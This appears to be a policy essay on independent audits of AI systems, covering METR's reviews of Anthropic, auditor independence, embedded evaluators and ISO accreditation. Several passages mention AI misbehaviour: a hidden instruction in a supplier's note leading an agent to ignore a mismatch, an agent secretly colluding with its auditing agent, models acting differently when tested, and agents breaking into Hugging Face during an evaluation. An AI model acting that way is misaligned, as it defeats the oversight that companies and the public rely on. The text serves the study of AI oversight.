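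A pass is stronger evidence when the audit detects more problems. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 developers have a serious problem, that AAL-1 audits detect half of these problems and AAL-2 audits detect nine-tenths, and that neither raises false alarms. If all 1,000 have an AAL-1 audit, 950 pass, of which 50 (5.3%) have a problem. If all have an AAL-2 audit, 910 pass, of which 10 (1.1%) have a problem. Brundage and colleagues do not attach detection rates to their levels, so in practice a reader can rank the two audits but cannot calculate how much less likely a problem is after an AAL-2 pass.

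An audit's level indicates how strong the audit was, not how safe the company is. If B's auditor had found that managers skipped a required check before a release, B would have the higher level and the worse finding. Developer A might have the same fault, but no number of queries to its model would reveal it. A buyer who chose B only because of its higher level would misread both reports, and one who chose A because its report was cleaner would reward it for allowing less scrutiny.

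Levels also don't help readers compare audits with different scopes. An AAL-2 audit of how well a company protects its models from theft does not answer a question about biological weapons, even one that an AAL-1 audit could answer. Each level also combines access, time, method and independence, which need not rise together. An auditor with almost complete access for only three weeks would fit none of the four descriptions well, and might be tempted to claim the higher of two possible levels. A level is therefore useful as a heading for the detailed disclosures but cannot replace them.

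### Reasons to withhold, and the replies

Publishing some details would help criminals. A test of whether a model knows how to make a weapon may contain the instructions, and a full account of how testers defeated a model's safeguards would teach others to do it. The Canadian institute proposes varying the detail by audience. Developers may need the full findings to fix the fault, and trusted bodies such as governments may receive sensitive material under controls. The public can still learn how the testers created and checked their questions, perhaps with made-up examples. McCaslin and colleagues add that an independent body should see whatever a developer leaves out of its report, and that the report should include a statement from that body.

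Publishing a test also makes its questions more likely to leak into training data. Developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so the Canadian institute thinks that only withholding a large proportion of the questions will substantially reduce the risk.

If an assessor keeps its test secret, outsiders cannot check it for mistakes. OpenAI lists wrong answer keys, missing files and unfair scoring among the common faults in evaluations. An assessor could let another assessor inspect the questions in confidence, or publish each set after retiring it. Either would expose faults without spoiling the current test.

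A developer can normally see an assessor's test questions even if the public cannot, because the developer's computers process every query. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a method that Google DeepMind helped to develop, in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The partners tried it on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but published the method without a score. An earlier demonstration, by the nonprofit OpenMined with Anthropic and the UK institute, used the small, outdated model GPT-2 and five rows of test data. The technique is promising, but these trials do not show that it can support a full assessment of a frontier model.

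Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details of how companies build and protect their models should remain confidential. They suggest that auditors work on company premises or on secured devices, and that only part of the team see the most sensitive material. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. However, a company that decides what counts as a trade secret can hide bad news. The public then depends on the assessor to say what is missing and whether it matters.

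### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR regularly includes statements about redactions in its work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a "redaction summary statement". It says that the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. In May, METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of a review of Anthropic, with an appendix on the differences.

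The limits of this approach became clearer in the autumn. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that there was little risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by acting on aims the company did not intend. METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the document and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's comments but changed no conclusions.

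The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

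An equally careful assessor who had only the public version could therefore have rated the monitoring more highly. The two assessments would have differed only because of access, but a reader who did not know what each assessor had seen might have thought one assessor was stricter. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that some evidence was private and said which way it had moved their judgement. Readers can adjust their own view in the same direction, but they cannot tell how far to adjust it or whether the examples justified the change.

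In November METR published two further pieces on the use of AI to speed up AI research, after an assessment with far more access, including extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

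In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they concealed.

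Greater access probably made METR's judgement better informed but harder for anyone else to check. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another assessor might well have read it differently. Readers cannot settle such a disagreement from a redaction statement, because only someone who sees the same evidence can offer a second opinion. Brundage and colleagues propose that an oversight body receive the unredacted reports and inspect the audit itself, but only at AAL-3 and above.

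## What makes an assessor independent?

An assessor is independent to the extent that it can reach an unwelcome finding, and publish it, without suffering for it. It can be free of the assessed party in one respect and tied to it in another, although professional codes mostly treat independence as yes-or-no and legal definitions vary. The ties depend on who selects the assessor, who pays it, who sets the scope of the assessment, who controls publication, what else the assessor sells to the client, and how often staff move between the two.

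### How honest assessors produce biased findings

A vendor's choice of assessor can bias results even when every assessor is honest. Suppose five honest assessors each independently have a 50% chance of passing a borderline product. A vendor that picks one at random has a 50% chance of a pass, but a vendor that can predict each assessor's decision, perhaps from their earlier reports, has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of finding at least one who will pass it.

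Payment can influence an assessor's judgement about whether a fault is serious, whether a failed test was a fluke and whether to spend another week looking. An assessor who hopes for next year's contract may settle each doubt in the client's favour and sincerely think every decision reasonable. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many assessors are small enough to depend on regular work from one AI company. Assessors also recruit from AI companies, and those recruits may still hold shares they cannot yet sell.

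A client that sets the scope of an assessment can narrow it until even an accurate result would not harm the client. Limited access may restrict an assessment as much as the contract does. For example, the academics who audited pymetrics examined only one product because they could not get access to the company's other tools, according to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*.

Letting clients decide whether to publish their audits distorts the public record, even when no report is altered. Some New York employers paid for a bias audit and then declined to post it, so the published ratios probably made the audited tools look fairer overall than they were.

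An assessor that also sells advice has more to lose than the assessment fee, and may end up reviewing its own work. A firm that designed a vendor's complaints procedure will be inclined to judge it sound. The usual example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud. Doing so goes beyond unconscious bias, but large consulting fees would tempt a scrupulous auditor too.

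Assessors who have worked for a developer know where its problems are likely to be, but they may also share its sense of which risks are normal. Those who hope to work there later have a reason not to seem difficult. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces career moves of this kind around the AI Evaluator Forum, the network behind the AEF-1 standard. The chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight had earlier advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and run the AI programme of a philanthropic fund. Bak-Coleman also argues that many of the network's members depend on charities whose donors invest in AI companies. His map of these connections contains no evidence that any particular evaluator's finding was wrong.

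### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest causal evidence comes from audits of factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, large polluting plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant used to choose its own auditor and pay them directly. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement for two years and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

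They divided 473 plants into two groups at random. One group carried on as before. For the other, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was enough to cover proper measurement.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
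- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

Under the old arrangement, reported readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when about 59% did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. The plants they audited then cut emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reduction.

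Plants were chosen by chance for the new arrangement, so the arrangement must have caused the difference. But every chosen plant got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show what random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish plants, whereas an honest report on an AI system often does not lead to a penalty.

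A companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), found that some auditors did good work even when the plants chose and paid them. Plants with those auditors incurred fewer costly penalties, so a few clients had a reason to want an auditor with a credible reputation. A market in which clients choose their assessors can therefore support some honest ones, though in Gujarat it did not support many.

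### Could anyone back-check an AI assessment?

Random assignment and central payment would work much the same way for AI, because neither depends on what the assessor measures. Back-checks are harder. A technician can test a chimney again and, allowing for daily variation, get the reading the auditor should have got. A second AI assessor can sometimes do the equivalent by running the same questions on the same version of a model, but the developer may have replaced that version by then. Repeating the test also doesn't show whether the first assessor tried hard enough to draw out what the model could do.

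Judgements about a company's monitoring or safety culture cannot be checked against a true value. If a second assessor disagrees, the first may have favoured the client, or the two may hold different standards, as the experts who rated mental health responses did.

Random assignment partly solves this problem. If a scheme assigns products at random, every assessor gets roughly the same mix of good and bad ones, so their pass rates should be similar. Suppose assessors pass 60% of products overall, and one of them passes 45 out of 50. An assessor of average strictness would pass about 30 and would seldom pass more than 37 by chance. The scheme can conclude that this assessor is unusually lenient without knowing the true state of any product. It could not detect leniency that all the assessors shared.

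The comparison also needs many assessments. It might work for hiring software, which many vendors sell, but it would not work for frontier developers, because there are only a handful and a thorough audit of one takes months.

### Three axes for auditing agents

AI agents raise a further problem, because auditors increasingly use AI to examine them. An auditor with no financial ties to a company may still run the same model as the company's agent and overlook the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, therefore grade each audit from 0 to 3 on three axes: who controls the auditor (principal independence, P), how much technology the auditor shares with the system it audits (substrate independence, S), and who could have altered the records without anyone noticing (evidence independence, E).

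| Grade | P: who controls the auditor | S: shared technology | E: the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, instructions, filters and tools | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the client pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records, with an outside witness who would expose later changes |
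| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from protected hardware that proves which program produced them |

The whole audit gets the lowest of the three grades, because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weak point. An auditor appointed by a regulator would get 3 for P, but if it ran the client's model on the agent's account of its own work, it would get 0 for S and E, and therefore 0 overall. A vendor that refuses to say which model it uses can get no more than 1 for S.

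Shared technology matters because similar models make similar mistakes. If *n* reviewers have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth only this many independent opinions:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families whose votes were worth about two independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between judges, since 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) is roughly 2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.3 independent ones.

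### A procurement agent audited three ways

Ghanem and Al-Bander's main example is an agent that compares a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery records and flags mismatches. In audit A, the agent writes a monthly statement about its own work. In audit B, the company's internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family to check the provider's logs. In audit C, an outside firm uses another vendor's model and a fixed rule-checking program, and works from records signed inside protected hardware.

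The percentages below are the share of faults missed by the agent that each audit would both find and report.

| | Audit A | Audit B | Audit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades for P, S and E | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 2, 3, 3 |
| Overall grade | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent ignore a mismatch | 0% | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| A supplier sends a duplicate invoice with a different payee | 0% | 5.9% | 90.0% |
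| An operator rewrites the log afterwards | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| The agent and the auditing agent secretly cooperate | 0% | 0% | 77.3% |

Under the model's assumptions, an auditing agent from the same family catches only 9.9% of the hidden instructions that the first agent missed, and an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, so 5.9% are both caught and reported. For the last two faults, that share is zero because the evidence would survive only in tamper-resistant records. In audit C, the outside firm catches 85.9% of the hidden instructions and reports 90% of those, or 77.3% of the total.

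Ghanem and Al-Bander say they chose these inputs rather than measuring them. Within the range they consider plausible, the 5.9% could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. The protocol grades only independence and the integrity of the records, so it can give a high grade to an audit that addresses the wrong question, a result they call "well-attested irrelevance".

In their results, an outside firm that uses the client's own model family finds and reports 8.9% of the faults it is worst at detecting, even with tamper-evident records. The corresponding figure for an internal team with different technology and the best records is 51.6%. A company that believed these figures would buy different technology before hiring an outside firm.

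The Gujarat experiment is a reason to doubt that advice. In the model, an auditor paid by the client reports 90% of the faults it finds. Under the old arrangement in Gujarat, clients paid their auditors, who reported violations at 7% of plants when 59% had them, or at most 12% of the true violations. With 12% in place of 90%, the worst result for audit C falls from 77.3% to about 10%. The substitution is rough because some auditors in Gujarat may never have taken proper readings, which in the model would be a failure to find the fault rather than to report it. Still, when a client has a lot to lose, the choice of who pays may matter far more than it does in the model.

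### How often auditors are external

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* is a scoping review of 58 documents, selected from 4,259, that describe audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. In about two-thirds of the documents, people in several roles shared the audit work, and in 46.6% the system's own developers took part. In aviation, where such audits are long established, external auditors must complete set training.

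The review reports that nearly 75% of the audits took an internal approach, and suggests access as a reason. Insiders can reach the training data and the model's parameters, which outsiders usually have to request. The figure seems to come from subtracting from 100% the 25.9% of documents that discussed outside vendors' involvement. If so, it is unreliable, because a document can describe an outside auditor without discussing vendors.

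The searches ended in November 2024. Most of the documents (65.5%) proposed an auditing method instead of applying an existing one, so the documents are better evidence of how researchers imagine an audit than of what companies do.

### Changing who selects and who pays

| Remedy | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | Whether to contribute |
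| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Whether to opt in |
| Cooling-off period | The developer | The developer | Almost everything except when it may hire the assessor's staff |
| Public assessor | The government | Taxpayers | How much access to give, unless the law requires it |

Koivula and Tlaie want leading developers to pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion would each pay about $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide which assessors qualify, choose among them, and pay them. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference and would have to stop assessing each developer after a set period.

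The fund would break the link between one assessor and one client, but its contributors would still share an interest in lenient assessments. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to convene the founding members. In *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, Steele (2026) draws on banking to argue that industry-run bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

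The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a more official version. A federal body would accredit auditors, fund them with fees from developers that opt in, and assign them to audits as a neutral intermediary. This is closer to the Gujarat arrangement, though Gujarat's plants had to take part.

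Garcia and Siegel Singh favour private auditors under federal supervision partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politics. The clearinghouse would face the same political pressure, and it would decide who audits each company. Choosing auditors at random would make it harder for officials to favour or punish a company than choosing them case by case.

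A cooling-off period stops people from taking a job with a company soon after assessing it. American law requires senior bank examiners to wait a year before they join a bank they have supervised. The same rule for AI assessors would make a future job at a developer less tempting, and a matching rule could keep former employees from assessing their old company straight away. These rules would make assessors harder to find, because few people can assess frontier models and many of them learned how at a developer. The developer would also still be free to choose and pay the assessor.

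Public assessors do not have to please a client. In NTIA's *fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024), a chapter of a US government agency's report, commenters warned that companies can capture the auditors they hire. The agency favoured more federal support for independent auditing and red-teaming. NIST has since begun to evaluate models on blind test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Developers have not seen this data, so they cannot tune their models to it.

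A government may want a national champion to do well in an assessment, or a disfavoured company to do badly. If access depends on voluntary agreements, as it does for CAISI's pre-release tests, a developer that dislikes the findings can also offer less access next time.

### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". This is the first of three proposed steps towards slowing AI development enough for safety work to keep up. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step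 immediately.

Amodei conceded that Anthropic's reports on its own models, however long, have an obvious limit: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as an admission that a report's length doesn't show how complete it is.

Embedding evaluators in AI companies would clearly improve their access. External testers have usually received a model shortly before release, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists what such testing misses. A model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it. Much of the risk depends on procedures, such as whether the company monitors every internal use of the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform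 Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and Apollo argues that no test of a finished model could have caught that. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, but that doesn't affect whether its argument is sound.

Critics replied within days that having access does not make an assessor independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR, the nonprofit Amodei had named as an example, is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff for the job and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to recuse itself.

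Evaluators who spend every day among a company's staff can gradually come to see things as the staff do, a problem called cultural capture. This can happen without bribes or threats. As evaluators learn why each shortcut seemed sensible at the time, they may stop recording it as a shortcut.

Banking, which Amodei cites as a precedent, has this problem. *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Government Accountability Office repeated its concern that the FDIC, a federal bank regulator, does not require the case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate. Evaluators invited in by a developer have the same daily contact with staff as bank supervisors do, but they don't work for the state and have no legal power to balance that contact.

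METR's conflict-of-interest policy uses a demanding test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a possible conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman applies that test to the whole network of evaluators and asks readers how they would feel if an oil company's inspectors had similar ties. In October, however, METR's staff publicly called part of Anthropic's August risk report "far from adequate", which suggests that they do not simply defer to the company. But they wrote that review after fairly light work, not after months in the company's offices.

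### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done so far

Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees would work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also engaged SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

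Anthropic partly answers the critics in its announcement, saying that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR fits that description more clearly than Accenture, which announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude models to business clients. A business partner is not a third party under the usual definition.

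Anthropic's control over publication has also changed. It could have vetoed METR's October review of its risk report. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that, under the new arrangement, the company cannot block METR's conclusions. It can still require redactions, as it did in METR's November assessment of AI research at the company. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

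On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, the arrangement would get no more than 2 for P, because the developer chose the evaluators. It would probably get 1 for E, because Anthropic controls the records they read, and seeing more of those records would not prove that nobody had changed them. If the evaluators used Claude to search the records for signs of misbehaviour by Claude, the grade for S could fall to 0.

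OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's pledge. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Nobody could hold OpenAI to Altman's promise, a weakness Gyges had also identified in Anthropic's pledge.

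In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and proposed that legislation should include embedded evaluators. A law could stop a developer from withdrawing access after an unwelcome finding. It would also have to stop the developer from choosing its evaluator, because Gujarat's plants were already legally required to have an audit when their auditors were reporting 7% instead of 59%.

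## What would accreditation check?

Accreditation is meant to check both that an assessor is independent of its client and that it knows how to examine an AI system, since an independent assessor may still lack that skill. An accreditation body reads the assessor's rules, questions its staff and watches it at work, then decides whether it is fit for one defined task.

### The system from the top down

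ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, jointly publish requirements for each kind of assessor and for the accreditation bodies themselves. A hospital's triage chatbot could involve all of these:

| Standard | Who follows it | Role with the triage chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Check the assessors in the rows below |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Certify how the vendor runs its AI work |
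| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Certify the chatbot itself against stated requirements |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Measure how many emergencies the chatbot misses |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifiers of individuals | Certify the people who audit the vendor |

Accreditation for one of these tasks does not cover the others. BSI is accredited to certify AI management systems, for example, but that accreditation does not cover its service for testing algorithms and datasets.

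Most accreditation bodies are national, so they have agreements to recognise one another's work. Evaluators from other accreditation bodies inspect each member of an agreement against ISO/IEC 17011, and members that pass treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. Sprinto's *ISO 42001 accreditation bodies*, a guide from a compliance-software vendor, explains that the International Accreditation Forum runs an arrangement of this kind, which makes an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate valid abroad. A similar arrangement covers the accreditation of laboratories.

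The vendor pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditation body. An accreditation body has many clients, so it depends less on any one of them than a small assessor does. But certifiers have some choice of accreditation body. BSI, for example, holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from three of them (BSI, 2026). Inspection by other accreditation bodies is the main protection against a lenient one.

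### One accreditation, step by step

A firm of security auditors that wants to certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 starts by applying to an accreditation body. The American one, ANAB, requires applicants to meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, the AI-specific standard ISO/IEC 42006 and ANAB's own rules, according to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*. ANAB also publishes each applicant's name and responds to every comment it receives within 30 days of the application. A former client could therefore raise a complaint before the firm is accredited.

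Next, the assessors review the firm's documents. India's accreditation body, NABCB, uses a form called the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which reproduces the requirements of both standards clause by clause. Beside each clause, the firm names the document that addresses it. The assessors mark "yes" or "no" and add comments, and the form has space for two rounds of replies. This review can reveal a missing procedure, but a firm could complete the whole form and still not follow its own procedures.

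For that reason, the accreditation body's assessors also go with the firm's auditors to a real client and watch them interview staff, choose records to sample and write up faults. They can see, for example, whether an auditor accepts a manager's word without asking for evidence. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to make their clients accommodate such observers.

The accreditation body keeps checking the firm after accrediting it. Under ISO/IEC 17011, it must assess the firm on site at least every two years and complete a full assessment cycle within five. If the firm stops meeting the requirements, the body can suspend, narrow or withdraw its accreditation.

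The firm has similar duties towards its own clients. It must visit each one every year, and people who took no part in the audit must decide whether to grant the certificate. It must suspend a client that persistently or seriously fails to meet the certificate's requirements, or that refuses a visit. A suspension normally lasts no more than six months. If the client does not fix the problem by the firm's deadline, the firm withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

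### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of any management system, such as one for food safety or data security. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets further requirements for certifiers of AI management systems.

Some of these concern the auditors. As NABCB sets them out, each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four years of full-time experience in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work with AI
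- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three full audits, in the past five years.

One year is a low minimum for someone judging how a company controls a complex model. The standard partly compensates by requiring the team as a whole to understand machine learning, bias and risk assessment, and to be able to trace a harmful incident to the weak point in the client's management system. Team leaders need experience of at least three audits, and information security audits count towards the three until 2027. Hardly anyone had audited an AI management system when the standard appeared, so some early team leaders may have experience mostly in security.

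The standard also sets a minimum length for an audit. The baseline depends on how many people do AI work at the client and what role the client plays. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by a firm that performs these audits, gives the figures in auditor days:

| People doing AI work | Client runs the whole AI life cycle | Client only uses AI | Client has several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
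| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

Certifiers adjust these figures for complexity, but they start from headcount, which is a poor guide to how much harm a system could do. A ten-person company whose chatbot advises patients at 300 hospitals would start at five days, while a 150-person company whose software sorts holiday photographs would start at 13. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, each yearly check takes a third of the original time, so the chatbot company would get less than two days a year. A frontier audit takes weeks even at the lowest of the four proposed assurance levels.

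To stay impartial, a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not recommend specific solutions or carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name. It also may not outsource certification work, and it must have insurance or equivalent cover in proportion to its clients' turnover.

The standard also requires the certifier to decide whether it can still do an adequate audit when a client withholds source code or records as confidential. If it can't, the audit cannot go ahead until the two sides agree on access.

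These rules remove the temptation to protect consulting income, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier. The client learns the auditors' names in advance and can ask the certifier to replace one if it has a valid objection. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the standard regulates who controls the auditor. It does not grade how much technology the auditor shares with the client, or whether the client could have altered the records.

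### Who is accredited so far

ANAB opened its programme in January 2024 and had attracted 15 certification bodies by the time ANSI published *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*. Schellman was the first to gain accreditation. DEKRA (2025) announced its accreditation in November 2025, followed by DQS (2026) in February 2026 and BSI in March. Perry Johnson Registrars has also gained accreditation, and Sprinto lists A-LIGN, SGS, Coalfire, TÜV and Sensiba as well. ANAB's earliest applicants began the process before the AI-specific requirements were final, because ISO/IEC 42006 was not published until July 2025.

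In Britain, UKAS began with a pilot that attracted eight applications. While processing them, it was still working out what its own assessors needed to know, according to its *Pilot accreditation update*. BSI (2025) announced the first UKAS accreditation on 17 November 2025, alongside one from the Dutch accreditation body. LRQA has since gained UKAS accreditation, and so has ISOQAR, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). The pilot is over and applications remain open, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

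More certifiers are joining, so these lists will soon be out of date. All the firms named here came from certification, accounting or security compliance, and none began as a specialist auditor of algorithms such as BABL AI or ORCAA.

### What accreditation leaves unchecked

A certificate for sound routines is not evidence of a sound model, even if the certifier is accredited. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise product labelling, and under ISO/IEC 17021-1 the audit is not a check of legal compliance.

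Auditors must gather evidence through interviews, observation and a review of records. They may use other methods, but they do not have to test the model. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare trusting an AI system with buying a car. Good practice at the factory matters, but buyers also rely on the tests the car has to pass.

Each check also covers only a sample. The auditors look at some of the client's records, and the accreditation body watches some of the auditors' work. If a certifier has 200 clients and the accreditation body witnesses audits at four of them, no outsider watches the audits of the other 196. A careless auditor may also take more care when observed.

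The public learns very little from the result. Anyone can ask a certifier whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but the audit report goes to the client and normally stays confidential. A hospital comparing two certified vendors cannot see that one had no faults while the other corrected six just in time to be certified.

ISO/IEC 17065 could fill part of the gap, because it covers certification of the product itself. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a product certifier to reuse an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead of repeating the same checks. The chatbot's vendor could then combine a certificate for its routines with a laboratory's test results. But someone would first have to set a requirement for the product certifier to certify against, such as a maximum share of missed emergencies.

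### Proficiency testing

Two assessors accredited to the same requirements might still reach different findings about the same system. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to monitor their auditors by watching them work, reading their reports and collecting feedback from clients or the market. These checks don't show whether another auditor would have found the same faults, and clients may well give better feedback about auditors who find fewer faults.

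Laboratories face a more direct check, called proficiency testing. An organiser sends the same item, such as a water sample containing a known amount of lead, to many laboratories. Each measures it without consulting the others, and the organiser scores the results. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to compare their results with those of others where suitable exercises exist.

The usual score is the z-score:

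z = (result − assigned value) / standard deviation for the exercise

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer. The standard deviation sets how much variation is acceptable. By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one below −3 or above 3 is unsatisfactory, and any other score is a warning.

Suppose four assessors test the same frozen copy of a triage chatbot and report the share of emergencies it misses. The assigned value is 10% and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points.

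| Assessor | Reported share missed | z-score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | −0.5 | Satisfactory |
| B | 13% | 1.5 | Satisfactory |
| C | 15% | 2.5 | Warning |
| D | 3% | −3.5 | Unsatisfactory |

Assessor D missed most of the chatbot's failures, so a vendor that wants a favorable assessment would have good reason to hire it. D's result in a single exercise might be unusually poor, but large negative scores year after year would show that its method is lenient.

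The outcome depends heavily on the standard deviation. If the organiser had chosen 4 points, D's score would be −1.75 and all four assessors would pass. Calculating the standard deviation from the participants' own results can hide a disagreement altogether. In the 2024 pilot, government institutes scored one model at 82.7, 77.5 and 73.3 on reading comprehension. The average was 77.8 and the standard deviation was 4.7, which gives z-scores of 1.0, −0.1 and −1.0. All three would pass despite the nine-point gap. With only three participants, this calculation can never produce a score above 1.2 or below −1.2. If the standard deviation had been fixed in advance at 2 points, the highest and lowest scores would both have received a warning.

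### What could AI assessors all test?

Many properties of AI systems have no true value comparable to the lead content of a water sample. The best candidates for test items are those in which the organiser has planted the answer.

| Task | Shared item | Source of the right answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating bias statistics | An invented file of job applicants, with some data missing | The organiser's complete file | Tests only the handling of data |
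| Finding faults in a model | A frozen model with built-in faults | The organiser's list of faults | Real faults may be harder to find |
| Judging an agent's behaviour | Recordings of the agent at work | A panel of experts | Experts may disagree |
| Auditing a management system | An invented company's records, with actors to interview | The organiser's list of lapses | Expensive to stage |

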